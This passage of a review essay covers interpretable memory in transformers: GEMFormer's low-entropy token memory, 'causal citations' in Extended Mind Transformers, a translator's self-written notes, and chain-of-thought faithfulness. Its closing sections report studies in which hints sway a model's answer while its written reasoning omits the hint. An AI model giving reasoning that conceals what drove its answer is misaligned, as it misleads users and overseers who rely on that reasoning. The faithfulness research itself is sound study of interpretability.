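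Neither explanation accounts for why the vectors at the evidence should change less. The interpretation in terms of prediction could be tested by masking each token and checking whether the same ones still fall below the threshold. If they do, the interpretation is probably sound. Sagirova and Burtsev ruled out that low entropy just picks out rare words, since tokens that occur fewer than five times in a HotpotQA document had a mean entropy of 0.465, almost the same as the overall mean.

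### From the least certain tokens to the most certain

Sagirova and Burtsev first stored the 200 tokens with the highest entropy, assuming that the tokens the model was least certain about would be the most useful. This didn't help. They then noticed that most tokens had high entropy in a fine-tuned RoBERTa, while the low-entropy ones were close to the answers and supporting facts, so they stored the low-entropy tokens instead. The new rule did well across whole datasets. But they based it on an observation, so its success only weakly supports the theory that relevant tokens are easier to predict.

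In other systems, high entropy is the useful signal. *Memory-Aware and Uncertainty-Guided Retrieval for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025) retrieves more text when the model is uncertain about the next token. *ARES* (2025) cites work showing that high-entropy tokens often mark points where reasoning can branch. These findings are compatible with GEMFormer's because they concern tokens the model generates rather than its input tokens.

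*ARES* also warns that the entropy of single tokens often reflects punctuation and function words. GEMFormer avoids this by deleting them with a stop-word list from NLTK, a language-processing library. That list includes "not", "before" and "after", so a sentence saying that someone was not American could leave only "American" in the memory.

The table gives the joint F1 on HotpotQA for each way of filling the memory. Standard deviations between runs ranged from 0.14 to 0.66.

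| Contents of the memory | Joint F1 |
|---|---|
| No memory | 63.16 |
| Tokens with entropy below 0.3 | 64.77 |
| The same rule, with the question hidden during selection | 64.09 |
| The 5% of tokens with the lowest entropy in each document | 63.59 |
| 200 tokens with the highest entropy | 62.85 |
| Tokens selected by RoBERTa before fine-tuning | 61.72 |
| Random tokens | 61.58 |
| 200 tokens of keywords | 61.44 |

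The gain of 1.6 points is small but probably real, since all three runs of the low-entropy model (64.07, 64.86 and 65.39) scored above the average without memory. Random tokens did worse than no memory, perhaps partly because they take up space. A memory of 200 tokens leaves 312 for the question and the text, so the document must be cut into shorter segments. A run with blank tokens in the memory would show how much of the loss this explains, but Sagirova and Burtsev don't report one.

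Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa selected tokens that were hardly more useful than random ones. This counts against the idea that relevant tokens are easier to predict, since the original RoBERTa was a better language model than the fine-tuned encoder with its old head. But the comparison may be unfair. If entropy was low almost everywhere, nearly every token would have passed the threshold, and which ones were stored would have depended on the limit of 200.

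Hiding the question during selection lowered the score by only 0.68 points, about as much as scores varied between runs. Without the question, the selector can't choose tokens based on whether it asks for a nationality or a date of birth. It may have learned which kinds of words tend to matter in HotpotQA, such as names and dates. In that case, the memory would show more about what is often important in such documents than about how the model approached a particular question.

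The F1 scores for the answer and the supporting evidence were mixed on the other two datasets. The fixed thresholds were 0.45 for 2WikiMultiHopQA and 0.2 for MuSiQue.

| Contents of the memory | 2Wiki answer | 2Wiki evidence | MuSiQue answer | MuSiQue evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 65.55 | 95.09 | 31.46 | 62.60 |
| Entropy below the threshold | 67.14 | 95.67 | 31.56 | 63.85 |
| Lowest 5% of entropy | 66.08 | 95.15 | 32.22 | 62.54 |
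| Highest entropy | 64.88 | 94.40 | 29.18 | 59.70 |
| Keywords | 63.98 | 63.13 | 30.30 | 63.43 |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the fixed threshold improved answers about as much as on HotpotQA. On MuSiQue, which was built to prevent shortcuts, it improved answers by only 0.10, well within the variation between runs. It improved the MuSiQue evidence score by 1.25 points, but using keywords gave two-thirds of that gain. The 5% rule did somewhat better on MuSiQue answers. All the scores may be slightly too high, because Sagirova and Burtsev reported the best of several thresholds and used development sets.

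Accuracy is also not a reason to prefer token memory to longer inputs. BigBird, a similarly sized model that handles longer texts by restricting which positions attend to each other, scored up to 67.8 on HotpotQA, according to figures that Sagirova and Burtsev collected. All of these models are very small by current standards.

The comparisons show that the choice of tokens affects accuracy. But each row comes from a model trained with a different kind of memory, so the scores don't show whether any one answer depended on a stored word.

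### Choosing again in every layer

GEMFormer fills its memory before it starts to answer. Klett and Ahle (2024), in *Extended Mind Transformers*, let a language model choose from the document repeatedly, for each token it processes and in each layer. They first run the document through the model in overlapping windows and save every token's keys and values. When the model answers a question, each query picks the *k* saved keys most similar to it. It then attends to them together with the text in the prompt:

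$$o = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{q\,[K_M; K_L]^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[V_M; V_L]$$

Here $K_M$ and $V_M$ are the keys and values retrieved from the document, $K_L$ and $V_L$ are those of the prompt, and the semicolon means the two lists are joined. Klett and Ahle measure similarity by the angle between vectors, so a key's length gives it no advantage. In their fact-retrieval tests, they set *k* to 12 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 4 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Neither model needed further training.

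The slots form a vector memory, but each vector is labeled with the token at whose position the model computed it. Klett and Ahle use these labels to report which tokens the model retrieved while writing an answer. Each layer makes its own selection, so they list the tokens retrieved most often across the whole model and call these "causal citations". In one example, also shown in Klett's talk *Going beyond RAG* (2024), the model says that the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck became a French citizen in 1971. The highlighted tokens include "1971" and parts of his name.

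Softmax gives every visible position some weight, so an observer can't use ordinary attention weights to rule out any token completely. With a separate memory, a query gives no weight to saved tokens it did not retrieve. If the retrieval record shows that no query in any layer retrieved a token, that token's saved keys and values had no direct effect on the answer.

The word at that position may still have had an indirect effect. The vectors saved in the higher layers already mix information from several tokens, so a retrieved vector labelled "1971" may contain information from "French" or "citizenship".

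The opposite inference, from frequent retrieval to influence, is weaker. A retrieved token may receive little attention weight or have a short value vector. Adding up retrievals across layers can also hide the decisive one. If a model with 32 layers retrieves "Grothendieck" in 25 of them and "1971" in two, the name would rank above the date in the citation, even if removing the date would change the answer and removing the name would not. The model might also have learned the date in training.

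Klett and Ahle have better evidence that the memory as a whole affects the answer. They built a test from Wikipedia articles by replacing the correct answers with plausible false ones. For example, they changed the songwriter of "These Boots Were Made For Walking" from Lee Hazlewood to Terry Allen throughout the article. The smaller model could access the article only through its memory, and it gave the altered answer to 38.6% of questions about articles of roughly 2,000 tokens and 33.5% at 16,000 tokens. The model is unlikely to have learned these answers in training, so most of them must have come from the saved vectors.

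They also give examples in which the answer changed with the amount retrieved. When they asked another model, MPT-7B, about Grothendieck, its answer was "early 1960s" with *k* at 5, "early 1970s" at 6, and 1971 at 7, 8 and 30. In a separate demonstration, Llama 2's answer changed from 1993 to 1971 when they let it retrieve three saved tokens instead of one wherever its entropy was above 0.60.

None of these experiments tests whether the cited tokens affect the model's output. A researcher could test this by deleting the most frequently cited tokens from the memory, running the model again, and comparing the effect with that of deleting the same number of other retrieved tokens. Klett and Ahle don't report such a test, so "retrieval record" would be more accurate than "causal citation". A written summary published with Klett's talk also describes the citations as retrieval provenance, not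 as proof of causality by intervention.

### Newer ways to choose

Several newer systems also select part of the input or retrieve text as needed. *Long Context Modeling with Ranked Memory-Augmented Retrieval* (2025) builds on MemLong, which retrieves saved keys and values but weights them all equally regardless of context. The newer system adds a relevance score to rank them. A ranking could make the list of retrieved tokens shorter and easier to read, but a high rank doesn't show that a token affected the answer.

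*Memory-Aware and Uncertainty-Guided Retrieval for Multi-Hop Question Answering* decides when to retrieve by comparing a token's uncertainty with a moving threshold:

$$\theta = \alpha \cdot \text{mean(entropy)} + \beta \cdot \text{mean(largest attention weight)}$$

The second term uses the largest attention weight that each token receives from any later token. A log of these numbers could show what triggered each search, but not how the model used the results.

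*Co-Evolving Graph and Text Memory for Training-Free Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) stores short, self-contained statements instead of single tokens. An extractor takes them from retrieved documents, which are not themselves stored. A second part of the memory records relations between entities as a graph. Statements are much easier to interpret than GEMFormer's lists, because they can show who was American and can keep the word "not". The system also reads and updates its memory at every step, so it can store the fact that Thom Yorke is Radiohead's singer and then use his name to search for his date of birth. But it discards parts of the graph that it classifies as low-value, so an observer who wants the full history would need a log of the deletions as well as the final memory.

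### Why this word and not another

The keyword rule is the easiest to explain of those Sagirova and Burtsev tried. They used YAKE, a program that scores words by features of the text such as how often and where they occur, so a person could check its choices by hand. But its memory produced the lowest score on HotpotQA. The low-entropy rule worked better and is just as easy to state, but the entropy at "American" depends on everything RoBERTa computed in all its layers. If "American" is missing from the memory, an observer can find out that its entropy was too high, but finding out why would take probes and interventions on RoBERTa's vectors, as with any other transformer.

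Changing the input can still reveal something about the selection. With the Derrickson and Wood document, a researcher could ask when the two men were born instead of whether they had the same nationality. If the selection depends on the question, "American" should become less likely to enter the memory, and "1966" and "1924" more likely. But hiding the question lowered performance on HotpotQA only slightly, which suggests that the memory might change less than one would hope.

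## What the stored tokens reveal about an answer

GEMFormer's memory for a HotpotQA question is short enough to read in seconds. Sagirova and Burtsev trained the model three times with different random seeds and examined what each version stored. All three used an entropy threshold of 0.3, but their average memory sizes differed more than fourfold. In the table, coverage is the percentage of supporting-fact tokens that the model stored in memory.

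| Joint F1 | Average tokens stored | Coverage | Coverage, right answers | Coverage, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65.39 | 50 | 30% | 30% | 31% |
| 64.86 | 24 | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| 64.07 | 11 | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The version that stored 11 tokens scored only 1.3 points below the one that stored 50, so an observer would see quite different lists of stored tokens from versions that perform almost equally well. Perhaps most of the extra tokens made little difference, or the version with the short memory found the same information in the text it was reading.

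Sagirova and Burtsev take these results as support for their hypothesis that larger memories help, but with only three runs, this order would appear by chance one time in six. Within each run, however, questions with larger-than-average memories tended to get worse answers. Sagirova and Burtsev suggest that larger memories contain more irrelevant tokens, which distract the model.

Another possibility is that some documents are harder. If several distractor paragraphs describe film directors, the encoder may pick out more tokens and the model may be more likely to answer wrongly, even if the stored tokens have no effect on the answer. Deleting the irrelevant tokens from large memories and rerunning the same model would help separate the two explanations.

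### How much of the memory is evidence

Sagirova and Burtsev write that "only about half of the memory is occupied by useful information". They base this on the average length of the supporting facts, which is 83 tokens. The share of the memory that comes from supporting facts is then roughly

$$\text{share} \approx \frac{\text{coverage} \times 83}{\text{tokens stored}}$$

This gives 24.9 tokens of evidence out of 50 stored (50%) for the run with the largest memory, and 17.4 out of 24 (73%) and 8.3 out of 11 (75%) for the other two. "About half" therefore fits only the largest memory, and the smaller memories contained a smaller share of irrelevant material.

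A ratio of averages is only a rough guide to a typical memory. For example, if one memory has 10 tokens, 9 of them evidence, and another has 90 tokens, 41 of them evidence, then half of the 100 tokens are evidence, but the average of the two shares (90% and 46%) is 68%. Memory sizes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 36 tokens in the run that averaged 50. The calculation also assumes that coverage doesn't depend on how long the supporting facts are.

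Even 50% is far better than chance, so GEMFormer's memories pass the test of relevance on average. In the HotpotQA tests of *PC-SubMax* (2026), a method for shortening prompts, the original prompts had about 1,550 tokens, judging by the reported compression ratios. In a text of that length, 83 tokens of evidence make up about 5%, so a memory of randomly chosen tokens would be about 5% evidence.

Coverage is harder to interpret. The supporting sentence "Scott Derrickson (born July 16, 1966) is an American director, screenwriter and producer." has 18 tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one. GEMFormer never stores the five punctuation marks or the words "is", "an" and "and", so it can cover at most 56% of the sentence. Answering the nationality question requires only "Derrickson" and "American", which are 11% of the tokens. A memory with "born", "July" and "1966" would have higher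 coverage but be useless for this question.

This may be why coverage was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. Counting how often the memory contained the words that decide the answer would be more informative, but Sagirova and Burtsev don't report this. They found that answers hardly depended on coverage up to 30% and got worse above that. But answers tended to be better when a larger share of the memory came from supporting facts. These findings are compatible, because the same amount of evidence makes up a smaller share of a larger memory.

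An observer can't calculate either figure for a new question, because both require knowing the supporting facts in advance. The observer can see the size of the memory, but an unusually large memory is at most a weak sign that the answer may be wrong.

### What a list of words leaves out

Each stored word is readable, but a list of words can lose track of who did what. Suppose that one of the two directors is American and the other British, and that the question asks which one is American. These two documents could produce the same memory:

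| Document | Memory |
|---|---|
| Derrickson is an American director. Wood was a British director. | Derrickson, American, Wood, British |
| Derrickson, unlike the American director Wood, is British. | Derrickson, American, Wood, British |

This would happen if "director" and "unlike" had too high an entropy to enter the memory. A reader would probably pair each name with the nationality that follows it, which is correct for the first document and wrong for the second. The list is enough to answer the original question, whether the two men had the same nationality, because the answer is no in both cases.

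The sample memory that DeepPavlov published has similar gaps. Part of it reads "starring, Sarah, Donald, Sutherland, June, born, July, 1935, Canadian, actor". A reader can guess that Donald Sutherland was born in July 1935, but it is unclear what happened in June, and Sarah's surname is missing.

To fill such gaps, the reader has to find where each stored token came from in the document, because the memory doesn't record which occurrence the model copied. This is easier when the token occurs only a few times. On HotpotQA, an average of 61% of the stored tokens occurred fewer than five times in their document, compared with only 16% on MuSiQue and 9% on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

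Language models can also benefit from seeing the words around a selected token. In *PARTREP*, Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt followed by a selection of its tokens. They warn that isolated tokens may lose relations expressed within a sentence, and that a selected token may be only a fragment of a word. On a multiple-choice science test, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 61.5% with isolated tokens, 64.6% with whole words, and 66.0% with one neighbouring word added on each side. Most of the gain came from completing broken words, and part of it may come from repeating more of the prompt, so this is only modest evidence that losing those relations matters to the model.

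### Evidence that bypasses the memory

The content of the memory matters on average, but Sagirova and Burtsev did not test whether editing a stored token changes a trained model's answer.

For many questions, the model doesn't need the memory. If both supporting sentences are in the segment it is processing, the relevant words in the memory only repeat what the segment already contains.

One supporting paragraph is often enough to answer a HotpotQA question. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, trained a BERT model that reads each paragraph separately and answers from the one it scores as most promising. It reached an answer F1 of 67.08, only a few points below the best models of the time. They also examined 100 bridge questions by hand and judged that only 27 required both supporting paragraphs.

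Reading the whole document at once also improves some models only slightly. *Longformer* (2020) introduced a transformer that can process 4,096 tokens together. The model's joint F1 on HotpotQA was 64.4, compared with 63.5 for a RoBERTa model that read the text in segments. The paper explains the small difference by suggesting that training on the supporting facts helps models find the relevant passages and then concentrate on nearby text.

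GEMFormer's final step, which takes the most probable answer from all segments, works well with such shortcuts. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, used nearly the same rule to detect what they call disconnected reasoning, where a model answers without connecting the supporting facts. Their test for a question with two supporting facts works as follows:

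1. Remove the first fact from the document and run the model.
2. Put it back, remove the second fact, and run the model again.
3. Keep whichever of the two answers has the higher score. If it is correct, the model didn't need to see both facts together.

XLNet, a language model from 2019, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. By this test, only 17.5 of those points came from connecting facts. The same test could estimate how many of GEMFormer's correct answers depend on a single fact, if the researcher removes the other fact before the model fills its memory. Otherwise the memory could still contain the removed fact.

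This shortcut should rarely help with the Derrickson and Wood question. Min and colleagues classify questions about whether two things are the same as ones that may require both paragraphs, depending on the text. Their single-paragraph model scored 56.16 on that category, close to chance.

### Evidence that has to go through the memory

When evidence is in different segments, an observer knows where to look for information passed between them in GEMFormer, but not in an ordinary transformer. If the sentence about Derrickson is in the first segment and the one about Wood is in the third, facts about Wood can reach the first segment only through the stored tokens.

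If the memory contains no nationality for Wood, the observer can conclude, without a probe or intervention, that the prediction from the first segment did not use a stored copy of it. In a transformer that reads the whole document at once, attention could have copied the fact to many other positions, and an observer can't rule that out by reading a list.

This conclusion has two limits. Neighbouring segments share 20 tokens, so both may contain a fact near the boundary. The selection of words can also carry information, since the entropy at "director" depends on the words around it, and that word's presence in the memory could in principle reflect a nearby word that GEMFormer did not store. The model is unlikely to learn to pass information this way, because GEMFormer selects tokens with a copy of the encoder that it updates only once per epoch, and the answer's training signal doesn't flow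 back through that selection.

The observer also needs to know which segment produced the final answer. "American" from Wood's sentence would be new information in the first segment but would repeat the text in the third. GEMFormer compares the predictions from all segments, so a log could easily include which segment's prediction was chosen.

The tokens passed between segments are much better for ruling out information the model could have used than for showing what it did use. RoBERTa's attention layers mix the stored tokens with the question and the segment, so in later layers, a head that attends to a memory slot receives information from all three, not only the stored word.

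The order of the words also doesn't show the order in which the model reasoned. In the sample memory that DeepPavlov published, the words appear to follow their order in the document. For the Radiohead question, if the paragraph about Thom Yorke came before the one about the band, his date of birth could precede the words that identify him as its singer. GEMFormer doesn't use the result of one hop to choose evidence for the next, so its memory holds possible evidence rather than a record of successive hops.

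### Giving the memory to ChatGPT

Another language model can take GEMFormer's memory as input. Sagirova and Burtsev tested this by adding the stored tokens to prompts for gpt-3.5-turbo. In some prompts they supplied the full document, and in others only the sentences that a retrieval system ranked most relevant to the question. The table gives the answer F1 for each combination.

| Text supplied with the question | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
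|---|---|---|---|
| Full document | 51.34 | 43.22 | 30.51 |
| Full document and memory | 57.34 | 51.27 | 35.98 |
| Retrieved sentences | 24.75 | 25.36 | 13.08 |
| Retrieved sentences and memory | 21.97 | 26.08 | 13.05 |

When ChatGPT had the full document, adding the memory raised its score by 5 to 8 points on each dataset. On MuSiQue, ChatGPT with the memory outscored GEMFormer, which reached 31.56. Recall, the share of words in the correct answer that appeared in ChatGPT's response, also improved, so the gain did not come only from shorter answers, which can raise F1 by leaving out unnecessary words.

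Token memory has a practical advantage over GEMFormer's internal vectors, which ChatGPT couldn't use without some form of translation. ChatGPT could use the stored words, even though it hadn't helped choose them, because both models use ordinary language. However, the experiment doesn't show that GEMFormer used the same words to reach its own answers.

It also doesn't show how much of ChatGPT's gain came from the choice of words. The prompts with memory included an extra instruction to use the memory to find information related to the question. Repeating text can also help. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) found that giving seven models each prompt twice, without asking them to reason step by step, significantly raised accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and significantly lowered it in none. Padding the prompts to the same length with full stops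 did not help.

Repeating a prompt helps because these models are causal. Each word can attend only to earlier words, so a word in the second copy can attend to the whole of the first. In the ChatGPT experiment, the memory came before the document, and the question came last. The model could therefore attend to stored words from the paragraph about Wood while it processed the paragraph about Derrickson. GEMFormer had access to the question when it selected these words, so they might also have given the model clues about what would be asked.

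The choice of tokens probably mattered to some extent. Widjaja and colleagues found that repeating random or easily predicted tokens helped much less than repeating surprising ones. A researcher could measure this for GEMFormer by replacing its memory with the same number of random words from the document and keeping the instructions unchanged. Sagirova and Burtsev report no such test with ChatGPT.

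DeepPavlov concludes that the memory doesn't contain the answer itself but directs the model to the relevant places in the document. This fits the results with retrieved sentences, where most of the document was missing and the memory brought almost no benefit. But ChatGPT's evidence F1 on HotpotQA, which measures how well it names the supporting sentences, rose only from 20.6 to 20.9 with the memory. If the stored words had led it to the right sentences, the score might have risen more, although it may also reflect how exactly ChatGPT copied the sentences.

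A more direct test would give ChatGPT only the question and the memory. *PC-SubMax* comes close to this in experiments that cut HotpotQA prompts to about a fifth of their length. Answer F1 ranged from 38.8 to 56.4, depending on how the remaining text was chosen. Selected text can therefore be enough for many answers, but the shortened prompts still had around 300 tokens, six times the average size of GEMFormer's largest memories.

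## Memory made of words the model writes itself

GEMFormer can store only words that the document already contains. A model that writes its own memory can also store conclusions, such as the fact that two directors have the same nationality, and it can write them as sentences, which show who did what. The drawback is that words the model writes, unlike copied words, may not be traceable to the document, and training may not reward the model for using words with their ordinary meanings.

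### A translator with ten words of notes

Sagirova and Burtsev (2024), in *Complexity of Symbolic Representation in Working Memory of Transformer*, examined such a memory in a model that translates Russian to English. They introduced the design in 2022, a year before GEMFormer. An encoder reads the Russian sentence, and a decoder writes the English one token by token. For every token, the decoder also predicts a flag, which is 1 if the token belongs to the translation and 0 if it belongs to the memory. Both kinds of token stay in one sequence, and the decoder can attend to all of them when it writes the next token. The model adds an embedding of the flag to the token's own embedding, so later layers can distinguish memory from translation. Once the memory holds ten tokens, every later token counts as translation.

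The paper gives the flags 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 as an example. With invented words, the sequence might look like this:

| Token | the | man | son | could | lift | heavy | not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The translation so far is "the man could not". The memory holds "son", "lift" and "heavy", which would be sensible notes for the rest of the sentence.

However, training does not require the notes to be sensible. The loss, the error that training reduces, excludes the memory tokens, so the model is never given an example of a good one. The notes are also partly random, because the decoder picks the most likely token at each step of the translation but samples memory tokens from the most likely candidates that together have 90% of the probability.

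Sagirova and Burtsev trained the memory model on transcripts of TED talks and compared it with a standard transformer. They also ran the memory model with attention to the memory blocked, so it still generated memory words but couldn't use them while translating. METEOR, another translation score, gives credit for synonyms and different forms of a word.

| Model | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 21.16 | 40.93 |
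| With memory | 21.30 | 48.81 |
| With memory, attention to it blocked | 20.56 | 47.75 |

Adding the memory raised BLEU by only 0.14. Blocking attention to it lowered BLEU by 0.74, to below the standard transformer's score, and Sagirova and Burtsev conclude from this that the memory matters. The model did depend on the memory, but some of the drop may have occurred because it was never trained with that attention blocked. METEOR rose by almost eight points with the memory and fell by only one when they blocked attention to it, so most of that gain doesn't seem to come from attending to the memory.

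On TED talks, the model usually repeated a single token in all ten notes. Before any further training, it most often used three different tokens for film subtitles and four for Winograd schemas (sentences with a pronoun that takes general knowledge to resolve), and an average of seven for software documentation. Sagirova and Burtsev rank the texts by difficulty in the same order. Unfamiliarity may explain part of the pattern, because the model had been trained only on TED talks, and after they fine-tuned it on each of the other kinds of text, it mostly repeated one token for those too. They also found keywords from the translation in memories for all four kinds of text, significantly more often for software documentation than for TED talks.

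Some memories look like notes. The memory for a subtitle about asking a friend to do something includes "ask" twice and "people" once. But the memory for a Winograd sentence about a man who couldn't lift his son because he was too heavy consists of "the" nine times and "it" once. In the translation, someone "couldn't rise up his son, because he was too bold". The ten slots are readable, but they contain nothing about the man, the son or anyone's weight.

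The word "the" probably appears in the memory because it often starts English sentences. The model uses the same output layer for memory and translation, and that layer is trained only on translation tokens. In all eight examples that Sagirova and Burtsev print, the model filled its memory before it wrote any of the translation, and several memories consist largely of words that could start the translation. One memory contains only "it", "we" and "you", and its translation begins "we have to do".

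A repeated "the" can still affect the output. At each "the", the decoder attends to the Russian sentence again and computes new vectors, and later positions attend to these vectors rather than to the bare word. Ten repetitions therefore give the model ten extra positions that can hold information about the source, and an observer can't learn that information by reading the words. Sagirova and Burtsev interpret the repetition as the model focusing on a specific term, which is hard to believe when the term is "the". A researcher could test whether the words themselves mattered by overwriting all ten with another common word while still letting later positions attend to them, but Sagirova and Burtsev report only the experiment that blocked this attention.

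### Reasoning steps as state

Most current language models write a much longer memory, called a chain of thought, when they reason before answering. Asked whether Derrickson and Wood had the same nationality, a model might write that Derrickson is American and that Wood is American, then answer yes. Later tokens can attend to each of these statements, just as the translator's decoder can attend to its notes.

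A model's chain of thought reads like an explanation, and many researchers use it as one. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 16 of 42.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that the text has a different function. They imagine a person who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but whose memory is wiped every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board, think, and add one word. The words only have to be useful in the next interval. They need not record all of the thinking, and they might be abbreviations or a private code. A language model is in a similar position, because it starts afresh for every token:

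$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

Here $S_0$ is the user's input, $M$ is one pass through the model, and $\oplus$ appends the new token to the sequence. The next pass depends only on the sequence, so the sequence is the state of the computation. Models save the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid repeating work, but they could recompute them from the text.

Levy and colleagues illustrate the difference between a state and an explanation with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each one depends on all the numbers before it:

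$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}$$

The sum for 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that writes down each number and rereads the list at every step needs the whole list to reach 42. But the list doesn't contain the formula, so a reader who sees only 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 would have to guess it. A program that worked out two numbers at a time and wrote down only the later one would leave 1, 5, 42, with half of the results missing.

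The written numbers might not be the values the program uses. A program could add 10 to every number before writing it and subtract 10 when reading it back. It would work equally well, but its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52.

An intervention would expose this code. If a researcher changes the 15 to 16, the program reads it as 6, computes 16 and writes that as 26. Someone who took the list at face value and applied the formula would expect 616. The list would therefore fail the test of use, because the reader's interpretation is wrong even though every number in the list matters to the result.

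The argument shows that reasoning text can mislead, but doesn't establish how often it does. Levy and colleagues state without qualification that the text is not a faithful explanation. The experiments don't justify a claim that strong, since results differ widely between models and tasks. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on so much human language may tend to use words in their ordinary sense. They also see a conflict between using the text as notes for the model and as an explanation for people, because the most efficient notes might be ones that people can't follow.

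### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Much of the evidence against written reasoning comes from experiments in which researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the answer switches to A, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The reasoning didn't acknowledge the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint changed the answer. When they placed the hint in the question's metadata or marked the suggested option with black squares, almost none of the reasoning acknowledged it.

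Models trained to reason at length have also done badly. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, cite a finding that they acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. Newer versions of the test are stricter about what counts as an effect of the hint. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and its hints suggest wrong answers, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

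Zaman and Srivastava object that the test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. Reasoning can leave out the professor's hint and still have helped to produce the answer. To check, they took the cases that the hint test had flagged and replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had mattered. For the smallest model and the professor hint, the answer changed in roughly 20–40% of cases. For the other two models, the share was mostly below 20%.

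They got higher figures by making the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time. In the smallest model, at least half of the texts they could examine contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. But the model gives that answer without writing any reasoning, so the result shows only that it relied on the knowledge, not that it read the words. The whole text also counts as faithful if just one step is influential.

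Their best experiment separates two routes from the hint to the answer. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the reasoning that the model writes for it, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the versions with the hint. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the two effects are averages over questions:

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\,], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\,]$$

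Adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning measures the direct effect, and removing the hint while keeping the reasoning it led to measures the indirect effect. This is the same design as editing a memory and its document independently.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect, which passes through the written reasoning, was above zero for every model and set of questions, so the models were using what they had written. Reasoning that never mentioned the professor still moved the answer towards the professor's choice, in part by making the other options less likely. The direct effect, which bypasses the text, was often about as large, so the written reasoning often carried only part of the hint's influence. The direct effect was generally larger for hints in metadata, which give the answer away, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the subtler black squares.

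Another of their arguments is less convincing. They sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 would acknowledge the professor. For one model it was close to 90%, which they take as a sign that the reasoning was incomplete for lack of space. But any chance above zero grows with more attempts. If each response independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 would do so about 89% of the time. A user normally reads only one response, which would usually leave the hint out.

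In the published version, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) extend the comparison to reasoning models and add that they don't claim all chains of thought are faithful. Their narrower conclusion, that a missing mention doesn't prove the text was irrelevant, is well supported.

### Tasks that need the writing

A model can notice a hint and follow it without writing anything. A LessWrong commenter made this point in response to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 paper on hints, and argued that written reasoning should be more trustworthy when a problem takes too many consecutive steps for the model to solve without writing. A single pass has a limited number of layers, and Biran and colleagues found that even the second step of a two-step question may start too late in those layers to finish. Writing down an intermediate result lets the next pass start from it.

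Jia and Mu tested whether harder tasks make the written steps matter more. They took correct solutions by Gemma 2 9B, inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table shows how often the model ended with a wrong answer.

| Tasks | Normal accuracy | Wrong answer after the inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
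| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BBH) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison isn't quite even, because Jia and Mu changed numbers or operators in the mathematics problems but inserted false statements in the other tasks. They therefore also tried false statements in school mathematics, which led to wrong answers in 6.5% of cases, and changed numbers in the multistep arithmetic of BBH, which did so in 64.5%. They attribute nearly all of the variation to difficulty, but the kind of error seems to matter too. On the three computational tasks in BBH, including the same arithmetic, false statements had produced wrong answers in no more than 24.2% of cases.

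A low figure in the table doesn't prove that the model ignored its steps, since it may have read the error and corrected it. Jia and Mu used another language model to separate the two cases, but the result depended on the instructions they gave it. Among continuations that didn't end in a wrong answer, the share counted as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. A small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, was less likely to carry errors through to its answer. This helps accuracy but makes inserting errors a poorer test of whether the steps matter.

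*Reasoning Theater* (2026) supports the link to task difficulty without altering any text. The experiments probed the model's vectors and, separately, cut the reasoning short to make the model answer at once. On MMLU, which mainly requires recall, both methods identified the final answer from the beginning of the reasoning, long before a second model could tell it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has very difficult science questions, both methods started at much lower accuracy and improved gradually as the reasoning went on. The model could often answer easy questions before it wrote out its reasoning, but it made progress on hard questions as it wrote.

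The most direct evidence comes from *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* by Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026). They asked models questions that took two to six hops through a list of facts about invented entities, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training. The models wrote down the result of each hop as a numbered step. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane then replaced one of these results with another entity, deleted what followed and let the model continue. The prompt also contained facts about the replacement, so they knew in advance which answer should follow.

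Qwen3 4B changed its answer to exactly the predicted one in 88.2% of 873 edits to its written steps. The prompt still contained the original fact, so the model was following its own written step rather than the document. This is evidence that the model uses its written steps on these tasks. Nobody has published comparable evidence for GEMFormer's memory.

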